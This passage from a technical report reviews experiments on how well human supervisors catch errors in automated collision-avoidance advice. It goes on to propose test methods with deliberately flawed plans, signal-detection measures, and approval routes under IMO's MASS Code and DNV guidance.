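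A better view ahead may even encourage passivity. A simulation of the plan shows own ship passing every target safely, which gives supervisors little reason to question it. But the simulation includes only the vessels that the CAS has detected, so it also omits the missing fishing boat. People like this layer for looking ahead, but it is poorly suited to revealing detection errors. Designers could leave unmatched radar echoes in the simulation as fixed points, and a stopped boat would then appear in own ship's path. A trial would be needed to find out whether supervisors would notice it.

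### A confidence figure that changed nothing

A system could warn people about its weak plans by stating its confidence in each one. *When Transparency Fails* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2022) tested this in a simple collision avoidance task. The confidence figure did not change how often people followed the advice or make their manoeuvres safer.

Pharmer and colleagues describe the experiment fully in their 2025 article. Fifty-six psychology students, working on their own computers, steered a ship clear of one other ship in 40 scenarios. An aid called Caskade advised them to turn left, turn right or stay on course. It gave equal weight to the passing distance, the size of the detour and the collision-avoidance rules. Their ship had to turn in 32 scenarios, and in eight of those the aid recommended the worse direction. Half the students also saw the aid's confidence, which was lower in scenarios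 where the better turn was harder to judge.

| Scenarios that needed a turn | Confidence shown | Wrong recommendations | Actual share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hard | 65–69% | 5 | 58% |
| 11 medium | 70–74% | 3 | 73% |
| 9 easy | 75–80% | 0 | 100% |

Students who saw the confidence figure followed the wrong recommendations 60.6 per cent of the time, compared with 51.3 per cent for those who didn't. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it is no evidence that the figure helped.

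The students were somewhat selective, accepting about 57 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 75 per cent of the right ones across both groups. They also followed the aid less often in hard scenarios than in easy ones. Pharmer and colleagues had expected the opposite, and think the students learned from their scores that the aid made mistakes on hard problems. If so, the students had already worked out what the confidence figure showed.

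The confidence scale may also have weakened the warning. The aid was right in just over half the hard scenarios and all the easy ones, yet its stated confidence differed by only about ten percentage points between the two. A supervisor who sees 67 per cent on one plan and 77 on the next has little reason to treat them differently, and neither figure indicates what on the screen needs checking.

In the scenarios with wrong recommendations, students who rejected the advice passed closer to the other ship (about 21 pixels on average) than those who followed it (56 to 58 pixels). Recommendations were judged on the detour and the rules as well as on distance, which may be why following a "wrong" one was often safer. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how far people agreed with the aid than of whether they would catch a plan that leads to a collision.

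The information students received beforehand seems to have mattered more. In a companion experiment, 72 students used a version of Caskade that was wrong in four of the 32 scenarios. The researchers told them beforehand that the aid took the collision rules into account. These students followed wrong recommendations 68 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent in an earlier study of an aid that ignored the rules. Their compliance with correct recommendations to turn left, which usually went against the rules they had learned, also rose from 48 to 61 per cent.

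Studies in this field rarely find that people respond better to both good and bad advice. But this comparison was between separate groups of students, and the aid had changed along with the instructions. The result therefore gives modest support for teaching supervisors, before they stand a watch, which factors the planner takes into account and which it leaves out.

### An accurate reason for a wrong answer

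A written reason seems more useful than a percentage because operators can check it. Patton and colleagues gave a written reason to half of the 126 people in their online experiment. Each participant moved a ship around a screen with six other ships, one of which was hostile. The hostile ship either closed in on the participant's ship or copied its movements. After the first five moves, an aid highlighted the most likely suspect in yellow, and it was right 87 per cent of the time.

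The reason shown was a running count, such as that ship 2 had shadowed the participant on 13 of the last 15 moves. People paused for about 2.3 seconds when it first appeared, up from 1.7 on the previous move, so they probably read it. They also rated their trust in the aid higher, 5.5 out of 7 instead of 5.0, but they did not identify the hostile ship more accurately. When the aid was wrong, people followed it 74 per cent of the time if they saw a reason and 68 per cent if they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

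Even an accurate count could support the wrong answer. About a quarter of all the ships' movements were random, and an innocent ship on patrol might happen to move in step with the participant's ship for a while. The aid would then highlight that ship and correctly report how often it had moved in step.

A CAS makes the same kind of mistake if a cross-current makes the target's heading differ from its course over the ground, and the CAS correctly calculates the encounter angle but uses the target's course rather than its heading.

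Patton and colleagues then took the aid away for the last two trials. People did worse than they had before using it, and those who had seen reasons did not do significantly better than the others. Two trials are limited evidence, but the result suggests that following an aid doesn't teach people to do the task themselves. A supervisor who is out of practice at working out encounters may struggle to recognise a bad plan, and may find it even harder to come up with a good one.

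### A reason that worked until the researchers added to it

The clearest success comes from Wright and colleagues' first experiment, which simulated a military convoy. Sixty people supervised three vehicles on a road route while watching camera feeds for threats and answering a commander's questions. When the map showed a possible hazard ahead, a software agent called RoboLeader recommended a detour. Six of its 18 recommendations over three half-hour missions were wrong. People could discover these errors from the commander's separate messages about whether a hazard was real or had cleared.

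One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw the reason for it, and a third saw the reason and the age of the information behind it, such as one, four or six hours. In this experiment, the map marked hazards only on the original route. In a second experiment, with 60 other people, the map also marked hazards on the proposed detour.

| What RoboLeader displayed | Hazards marked on original route: wrong advice accepted (of 6) | Right advice rejected (of 12) | Hazards marked on both routes: wrong advice accepted (of 6) | Right advice rejected (of 12) |
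|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 3.75 |
| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 3.80 |
| Recommendation, reason and age of information | 2.65 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 3.10 |

In the first experiment, giving a reason cut the acceptance of wrong advice from more than half to about a fifth. People who saw a reason rejected sound advice about as often as people who saw none, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad.

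The reason probably helped because people could use it to tell which message mattered. If RoboLeader recommended a detour because of fog, and the commander had reported that the fog had cleared, they could see that the advice was out of date. Patton's participants had no such message and could only check the aid's count against their memory of how six ships had moved.

Adding the age of the information removed most of the gain. Wright and colleagues think this happened because the age was ambiguous, which encouraged complacency. A six-hour-old hazard report may be out of date or still accurate, and people can't tell which from its age alone. Those who could not interpret the age seem to have relied on the agent's recommendation.

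The age of data matters on a ship too, so the display should not omit it. A designer can show what the age implies. If the display shows only "AIS report 3 minutes old", the supervisor has to work out how far the target may have moved. For a target at 11 knots, the display could add "may have moved 0.55 miles" and draw a circle with that radius around the mark.

In the second experiment, giving reasons made no significant difference. People who could see the hazards on both routes accepted few wrong recommendations even without a reason, but they also rejected about three or four of the 12 sound ones. On average they made just over 13 correct decisions out of 18 with every version of the display, compared with 14 to 16 in the first experiment. The comparison is rough because different people took part, but seeing more of the surroundings appears to have made people more willing to overrule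 the agent, whether it was right or wrong.

Showing more of the traffic does not fully solve automation bias, because overruling a sound plan also carries risks at sea. The supervisor also needs to know how the traffic affects this plan.

In the first experiment, the group that caught the most errors rated the system lowest for usability, at about 41 out of 56, compared with 47 from people who saw no reason and 46 from those who also saw the age of the information. A reason that keeps exposing an agent's mistakes may make the agent seem less pleasant to work with. Navigators' preferences may therefore be a poor guide to which layers a ship's display should include.

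The researchers excluded five recruits across the two experiments who fell asleep during their sessions, so the figures leave out the most complete failures to keep watch.

### Choosing between unmanned vehicles

Results seem more encouraging in experiments where software recommends an unmanned vehicle for a mission. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites experiments by Mercado and colleagues (2016) and Stowers and colleagues (2020) in which people used such advice more accurately when the display was more transparent, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. Information about uncertain conditions, such as how fog might affect a vehicle's speed, could also raise the share of correct advice that people accepted.

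Accepting more correct advice is useful, but it would not stop a wrong manoeuvre. Two later experiments by Tatasciore's group used the same type of task and measured acceptance of correct advice separately from rejection of wrong advice. Transparency made people better overall at telling correct advice from wrong, but most of the gain came from accepting more of the correct advice. People also became more inclined to agree with the software in general. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people with a more transparent display rejected less of the wrong advice.

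The 2024 experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also tested confidence labels, which brought no overall benefit. 131 students each completed 200 missions with software that was wrong a quarter of the time. About half of them saw each recommendation labelled as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When the label was "somewhat", these students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, and they took longer to decide.

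Pilots reacted similarly in McGuirl and Sarter's earlier study of aircraft icing. Those who saw the system's confidence change from case to case were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But many made it a rule to disagree with the system when its confidence was low, even though it was sometimes right. A confidence figure can make people more cautious, but they must still work out for themselves whether a particular plan is wrong.

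The benefit of transparency seems to depend on how reliable the software is. Gegoff and colleagues (2023) told participants before each block of missions how reliable the advice would be. A more transparent display helped them reject wrong advice in the less reliable blocks. It did not stop them from accepting wrong advice from highly reliable software, possibly because they saw no need to examine the details. A CAS approved for service would be more like the highly reliable software.

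### When people have other things to watch

To catch an error, operators sometimes have to notice something that the automation doesn't report. Nuclear operators became worse at this in Skraaning and Jamieson's third experiment, where the automation had its own screens. But the deviations they missed were in the plant rather than in actions proposed by the software. Operators responded faster in the two earlier experiments, but that doesn't show they would have rejected a wrong action.

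*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drawback among 24 US Army aviators. The aviators handled several tasks at once on a computer, and software could take over some of the work when it estimated that they needed help with their workload. A display showed what the automation was doing and why in only two of the four sessions. The researchers also varied whether the aviator chose to hand over a task or the software took it.

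In a study by Vogl and colleagues, the more transparent display raised aviators' workload and made them worse at monitoring their systems. They also scored lower with it on understanding the situation and projecting how it would develop. Results were best when the display left out the automation's reasons and the aviators chose when to hand over. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing the reasons only in selected phases of a task or on demand.

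These findings concern workload, awareness and trust, so they do not show whether the fuller display would have made aviators better or worse at catching the automation's mistakes. But they suggest that a supervisor with six ships might find a fuller display more tiring than the 34 navigators did.

### What might help a supervisor reject a bad plan

The best evidence supports giving people reasons they can check against information from outside the software. RoboLeader's reasons helped when a commander's message could contradict them. Pharmer's students had nothing to check a percentage against, and the count of moves showed Patton's participants only the evidence that had already misled the aid.

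Each reason that a collision avoidance system (CAS) displays should name a fact and its source, so that the supervisor can check it. If the display reads "Slowing: vessel ahead engaged in fishing (AIS status)", the supervisor can look at the camera feed, where the vessel's lights or shapes may show that it has finished fishing. A message such as "Plan confidence 82%" doesn't give the supervisor a specific fact to check.

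A reason of this kind depends on the software detecting the relevant vessel, so it can't replace the detection marks over the radar picture. The experiments on written reasons offer little guidance on missed vessels, because participants had to judge a recommendation, not search for something the software had missed.

Training is a cheaper measure, and Pharmer's companion experiment gives it some support. For example, supervisors who know that the planner assumes targets will hold their course can watch for a fast ferry about to turn into harbour, without having to read that assumption on every plan.

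The convoy result is hard to apply directly to ships. The simulation paused once supervisors had acknowledged a recommendation from RoboLeader, so they had time to decide. Under a time-limited veto, the ship would turn unless the operator objected in time. The convoy supervisors also had only to accept or reject a detour, whereas an avoiding manoeuvre can be wrong in its direction, size or timing. A turn that is slightly too small is much harder to recognise as an error than a detour around fog that has cleared.

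Experienced mariners could be better at catching a wrong manoeuvre than the participants, most of whom were students or people recruited online, because they already know what a sound manoeuvre looks like. But they may also be confident enough to overrule a correct plan, as some of the navigators on the Norwegian fjord did.

The most serious obstacle is that errors are rare. In the experiments that counted wrong acceptances, the advice was wrong between about one time in eight and one time in three, and many participants learned quickly whether they had decided well. If a CAS instead proposed a bad manoeuvre once in 200 alerts, the coastal supervisor with 48 alerts in a watch would see one about every four watches. On the open ocean, with 12 alerts in a watch, a supervisor would see one about every 17 watches.

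Most bad manoeuvres would not end in a collision. Two ships would pass closer than they should, or the other crew would make room without saying so, and the supervisor might never learn that the plan was wrong. Supervisors who rarely see an error, and rarely hear about the ones they missed, have good reason to trust the next plan. Gegoff's results suggest that a more transparent display protects them least in these conditions.

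## Testing a display and getting it approved

A collision avoidance system in service may propose a bad manoeuvre only once in 200 alerts, so a designer has to put errors into the test deliberately. The test also needs ordinary traffic in which the system's plans are sound and the operator should accept them. The 70 situations that van de Merwe and colleagues built for studying transparency are a good published starting point.

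### Seventy traffic situations

A navy-certified navigator with five years' experience created the situations in a desktop simulator. They break down as follows:

| What the situations cover | Head-on | Crossing | Overtaking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic encounter | 10 | 8 | 8 | 26 |
| No collision risk | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Own ship stands on | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Target restricted in its ability to manoeuvre | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
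| Land nearby | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| **Total** | **22** | **24** | **24** | **70** |

The count is zero because neither vessel stands on in an ordinary head-on encounter. In half of the situations own ship can turn freely, and in the other half an obstacle rules out some manoeuvres. In a published example where own ship stands on, the obstacle limits the target instead, which makes sense because the target has to give way. Traffic density was another criterion, but the counts don't show how many situations had heavy traffic.

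The 12 situations without collision risk are useful because they show whether supervisors object when the CAS rightly does nothing.

Two independent navigators, with five and eight years' experience, then spent a day and a half checking the set. For each situation, they stated whether own ship was in a collision situation, what type it was, and whether own ship had to give way or stand on. They also rated each situation's realism, complexity and likelihood on seven-point scales. The team compared these answers with what it had intended, discussed the differences and revised the situations.

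Other test teams should copy this step, because nobody can score a supervisor's answer if navigators disagree about own ship's duty. But two people make a small panel, and discussion tends to hide disagreements. Members of a larger panel could answer separately, and the team could report how often they agreed before discussing their answers. It would be useful to keep the situations that still divide the panel as a separate group, since real encounters also fall near the border between two rules.

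A test for approval would have to add the weather, technical faults and simultaneous conflicts that this set leaves out, such as a fog bank, a radar that loses a target, and two ships towards which own ship has opposite duties. The set also has no criterion for judging the system's plan wrong. When the team later showed two navigators five of the situations with the transparency layers added, it asked how they thought the system would solve the conflict, not how they would solve it themselves. That question tests whether a display is understandable, but someone who has to approve the plan needs to answer both questions.

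### Adding wrong manoeuvres

The fairest way to add errors to a test is to write a sound plan and a flawed one for each traffic situation and show each version to half the supervisors. Because the traffic is the same in both versions, any difference between the two groups' decisions comes from the plan.

The flaws should arise at different stages of the system's work, because a display may reveal one kind and hide another. Earlier examples supply four:

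- **Detection:** the CAS has missed the stopped fishing boat, and the turn to 030 degrees points own ship at it.
- **Classification:** the label is "crossing, stand on" although own ship is 115 degrees from the target's bow and therefore overtaking.
- **Planning:** own ship turns to 030 degrees but returns to 000 after six minutes, which brings it within 0.29 nautical miles of the target.
- **Steering:** the plan is sound, but the ship stops turning at 015 degrees. It would then pass at about 0.6 nautical miles instead of 1.4.

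Flaws should also vary in size. Almost any display will help a supervisor reject a turn towards the target, so a test with only gross errors makes every display look good. The panel of navigators should also judge the flawed plans, without knowing which ones the team considers flawed, because the team can easily mislabel them. In Pharmer's experiment, following a "wrong" recommendation often left more room than rejecting it.

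Deciding how many plans should be wrong is harder. If one in five is flawed, a session produces enough errors to compare two displays, but supervisors also learn to be suspicious. A second part of the test could therefore imitate a normal watch, with hours of sound plans and one flawed plan near the end. Each supervisor would provide only one result unaffected by suspicion, because the error would put them on guard. If 29 supervisors took part and all caught the error, the team could be 95 per cent confident that the true miss rate was below 10 per cent, but a single miss would weaken that conclusion considerably.

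Neither part should tell supervisors after each decision whether they were right, because at sea they would seldom find out.

### What each measure can hide

Researchers can freeze a scenario and ask questions to find out what a person has taken in, but the person may score well by remembering a label. In the crossing encounter, someone who has read "give way" can state own ship's duty without having looked at the target. Researchers learn more by asking the same question when the label is wrong, because then only a person who has worked out the duty answers correctly. The questions also show participants what the researchers consider important, and people who have had to state a passing distance will look for it next time.

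Workload ratings usually come from a questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index, in which supervisors rate mental demand, time pressure, effort and similar factors after the task. A single rating can hide a brief peak in workload, such as when two alerts arrive together. A low rating may mean that the display saved the supervisor some work or that the supervisor didn't check the plan, so it is easier to interpret alongside a record of what the supervisor looked at and decided.

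Comprehension time is meaningful only if the tester checks what the participant understood. If timing stops when a participant presses a button marked "understood", the fastest display may be the one that gives people false confidence. The tester should ask what own ship will do and why, and report the times for wrong answers separately. Because an average can hide slow responses, the test should also include the real countdown and count any objection made after it ends as an acceptance.

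Whether people like a display matters because they tend to switch off or ignore one they dislike. But in the convoy experiment, the group that caught the most errors liked the system least. Testers can ask supervisors which items they would remove, then check whether those items helped anyone catch an error.

Accepting or rejecting plans is the test task closest to the real job, but a supervisor can reject a bad plan for a bad reason, such as misreading a route line. Supervisors should therefore explain each rejection and say what they would do instead. Testers can then run the replacement manoeuvre in the simulator and check whether it leaves more room than the rejected plan.

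#### Where people look

Eye tracking may give a more objective record than questionnaires. In *Proposed method for analysis of eye tracking data from unmanned ship operation*, Høstmark, Strømmen and colleagues (2023) tried it with eight trained navigators, four from a ferry company and four from Norway's vessel traffic service. Each spent about 12 minutes watching three uncrewed cargo ships cross the Oslofjord. Two screens showed maps at different scales and a third showed video from the ships.

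Software matched the view from the eye-tracking glasses to the screens and calculated the share of time each person spent looking at the maps and at the video. Two of the eight recordings were unusable. For five of the other six participants, the share spent on the maps settled between 60 and 90 per cent. The sixth looked slightly more at the video.

The most important event was a leisure craft on a collision course with one of the ships. The researchers expected participants to intervene or take manual command. They dropped two more recordings because of poor data, which left four participants. All four looked at the video more as the situation worsened, although the script describes the craft as visible on the map but not in the onboard camera view. The gaze data can't show whether they were searching the video for the boat, had seen it there, or were checking something else. Even if they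 looked at the boat, they may not have recognised the danger.

The scenario was a recording, so participants could only say what they would have done. In another event, a ship hit the dock at 10 knots without slowing, and no order from a participant could have changed that. A recording makes comparison easier because everyone sees the same traffic, but it can't show whether an intervention would have come in time or worked.

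Eye tracking is most useful for explaining why a supervisor missed an error. If the supervisor accepts the turn towards the fishing boat without looking at the boat's radar echo, the display has failed to draw attention to the echo. If the supervisor looks straight at the echo and still accepts the turn, they more likely failed to recognise what it showed, and a brighter mark may not help.

### Two displays and 40 proposals

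A display can raise accuracy, the share of correct decisions, while leading supervisors to approve more bad manoeuvres, and a tester needs to know why. In an invented example, supervisors use each of two displays to judge 40 proposals, eight of which are flawed.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans rejected (of 8) | 6 | 4 |
| Sound plans rejected (of 32) | 4 | 1 |
| Correct decisions (of 40) | 34 | 35 |
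| Accuracy | 85% | 87.5% |
| Flawed plans that go ahead | 2 | 4 |

Display B is more accurate but lets through twice as many flawed plans.

Signal detection theory separates two influences on a supervisor's accuracy: sensitivity (d′), which is how well they can tell flawed plans from sound ones, and response bias (c), which is how readily they accept or reject plans. The theory assumes that each plan causes some amount of doubt, that flawed plans cause more on average, and that a supervisor rejects a plan when the doubt passes a personal threshold.

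Let H be the share of flawed plans that supervisors reject and F the share of sound plans that they reject. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means that people lean towards accepting. For the two displays:

- **Display A:** H = 6/8 = 0.75 and F = 4/32 = 0.125, so d′ = 0.67 − (−1.15) = 1.82 and c = −½ (0.67 − 1.15) = 0.24
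- **Display B:** H = 4/8 = 0.50 and F = 1/32 = 0.031, so d′ = 0 − (−1.86) = 1.86 and c = −½ (0 − 1.86) = 0.93

Sensitivity is almost the same, so supervisors can tell sound plans from flawed ones about equally well with either display. The displays differ mainly in bias, in that supervisors need much more doubt before they reject a plan on display B. If they used the same threshold with display B as with display A, they would reject about 76 per cent of the flawed plans and 12 per cent of the sound ones, nearly the same as with display A. Instructions or training might shift the threshold that far without a change to the display.

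The value of the extra caution depends on how common errors are and how much harm a needless rejection does. Suppose that in service five plans in 1,000 are flawed and the rejection rates stay the same. For every 1,000 plans, display A would let through 1.25 flawed ones on average and display B 2.5. But display A would also cause about 124 needless rejections, against 31 with display B, or roughly 75 more for each additional flawed plan stopped. That may be acceptable if a rejection only makes the CAS calculate again, but not if the ship turns back in front of another vessel. In practice the rates would probably change, since people who rarely see an error tend to accept plans more readily.

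Eight flawed plans are also too few to establish that the displays differ. If the decisions are independent, six rejections out of eight are compatible with a true rejection rate anywhere from about 35 to 97 per cent, and four out of eight with a rate from about 16 to 84 per cent. One more needless rejection with display B would lower its d′ from 1.86 to 1.53. A reliable comparison needs many more flawed plans, spread over many supervisors, with the two rates calculated for each person. If someone rejects all or none of the plans in a group, z becomes infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of plans.

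### What the MASS Code asks for

No regulator requires this calculation, but IMO's MASS Code gives a designer good reason to do something like it. The Code is still voluntary. In December 2026, IMO's Maritime Safety Committee is due to set up a working group to plan an experience-building phase. Work on a mandatory code follows in 2028. IMO is expected to adopt that code by 1 July 2030, and it is due to enter into force 18 months later.

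The Code's wording on information is broad. Under the Code, operators should have ample time and sufficient information, and software should give them "accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information". Software should also be transparent and explainable for all decision-making processes. An autonomous navigation system should have a means of making its information and "all analysis" accessible as necessary, and a remote control station should present information in a form operators can understand.

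Van de Merwe left open whether the supervisor or the system should notice that a CAS has left the conditions it was designed for. Under the Code, the system should be able to detect this itself, and there should be an alert when a critical system exceeds those conditions or is about to.

The five steps of approval are preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. Several of the documents in this process are relevant to a transparency display.

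| Part of the approval | What the Code asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Task allocation summary | A division of work between people and systems that lets the authorities evaluate operators' expected workload and cognitive support | How to measure workload, and how much is too much |
| Verification and validation plan | Coverage of high-risk functions, faults, and incorrect or unexpected inputs | Whether to show operators flawed plans, and how many |
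| Validation with users | Active involvement of remote operators in "real-case scenarios" | How many operators, with what experience, and what they have to achieve |
| Evaluation criteria | A level of safety expected of a conventional ship, with criteria agreed with the flag state | The pass mark |

The Code's chapters on software, navigation and remote operations do not list what a collision avoidance display must show, and they do not mention freeze questions or rejection rates. Very different screens could meet the wording on transparency, including one that showed all the system's analysis and overwhelmed the supervisor.

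The chapter on risk assessment calls for designers to use the verification and validation plan to verify that the safety measures they rely on are effective. If the risk assessment assumes that a supervisor will stop a wrong manoeuvre, the supervisor is one of those measures, and the plan should test whether supervisors do stop wrong manoeuvres. A demonstration in which the CAS is always right would not show whether they do.

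Simulation is the obvious place for such trials, but the Code does not accept it as a replacement for the full-scale test. It recommends model tests or simulations beforehand. Steering a real ship towards a fishing boat to test whether the supervisor objects would be unsafe, but during a sea trial the display could show a flawed plan that is not sent to the rudder, while an officer on board keeps control. The supervisor would then experience the radar noise, data link delays and countdown of a real voyage.

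A designer could set a pass mark by taking the phrase about conventional ships literally. Officers on a simulated bridge, without a CAS, would handle the same situations as the supervisors ashore. If the supervised ships passed too close more often than the officers' ships, the arrangement would fail by the Code's standard. If they did so less often, the designer would have an argument for the flag state that doesn't depend on an arbitrary percentage.

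Approval covers the arrangement the designer tested. In the Code's example, a centre is approved for controlling one ship, and adding a second may require a review of the assumptions behind the approval. Passing a test with one ship per supervisor therefore does not show that a display works with six. Software updates that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability can also require an additional survey. A designer who changes the labels or the planner should at least repeat the trials with flawed plans, even if the update looks cosmetic.

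### DNV's guideline and class notations

A shipowner may also want a classification society, which checks ships against technical rules, to assess the design. DNV's guideline for this purpose is DNV-CG-0264, *Autonomous and remotely operated ships*. A standards catalogue lists the 2021 edition as current, but catalogues can be out of date, so a designer should check with DNV.

The guideline uses MSC.1/Circ.1455, an older IMO circular on approving alternative designs, as its baseline, and DNV acts as a third-party verifier for the flag state. The MASS Code bases its approval process on the same circular, so much of the evidence prepared for one should be usable for the other. According to DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping*, the guideline describes how to qualify first a concept and then its systems. Where no rule exists, the designer describes the intended operation, identifies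 its risks and reduces them.

Since January 2025, DNV has also offered class notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships. These are formal labels that a ship can earn, and they build on the guideline and add functional requirements. DNV distinguishes them by function (such as navigation), by where control takes place, and by category: remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy or full autonomy.

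The categories roughly match the arrangements a supervisor may work under. A CAS that waits for approval resembles decision support, where the operator chooses whether to act on the system's advice. A CAS that acts unless the operator vetoes its plan within a set time is closer to supervised autonomy. DNV describes this as an arrangement in which the system can act without waiting for an acknowledgement, but a person learns of its intentions in real time and can stop or override it.

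The most specific transparency condition in DNV's public account is that operators be told the system's intentions in real time. Van de Merwe's minimum layer would probably meet this condition, and so would the bare route line that misled several students. The account includes no test of whether the operator has understood the intentions or could recognise a wrong one. DNV says its risk-based approach is deliberately broad because it expects designs that nobody has thought of yet.

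Broad requirements are a sensible way to regulate a young technology, but they leave the quality of the evidence to the people who want the approval. For example, a designer can satisfy one with a questionnaire that eight navigators filled in after a smooth demonstration. To get better evidence, a verifier can ask how many flawed plans the test included, what share of those the supervisors rejected before the deadline, and what share of the sound plans they also rejected.

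The experience-building phase could eventually supply figures from real ships. IMO's road map includes an agreed template for collecting data, a shared repository and a series of summary reports before the mandatory code. The Code already calls for logs detailed enough to reconstruct automated decisions, kept for at least 30 days. If the template also covered how often supervisors overrode a manoeuvre, how much time they had, and whether later reviewers agreed with them, regulators writing the mandatory code could base a pass mark on better evidence than simulator results.
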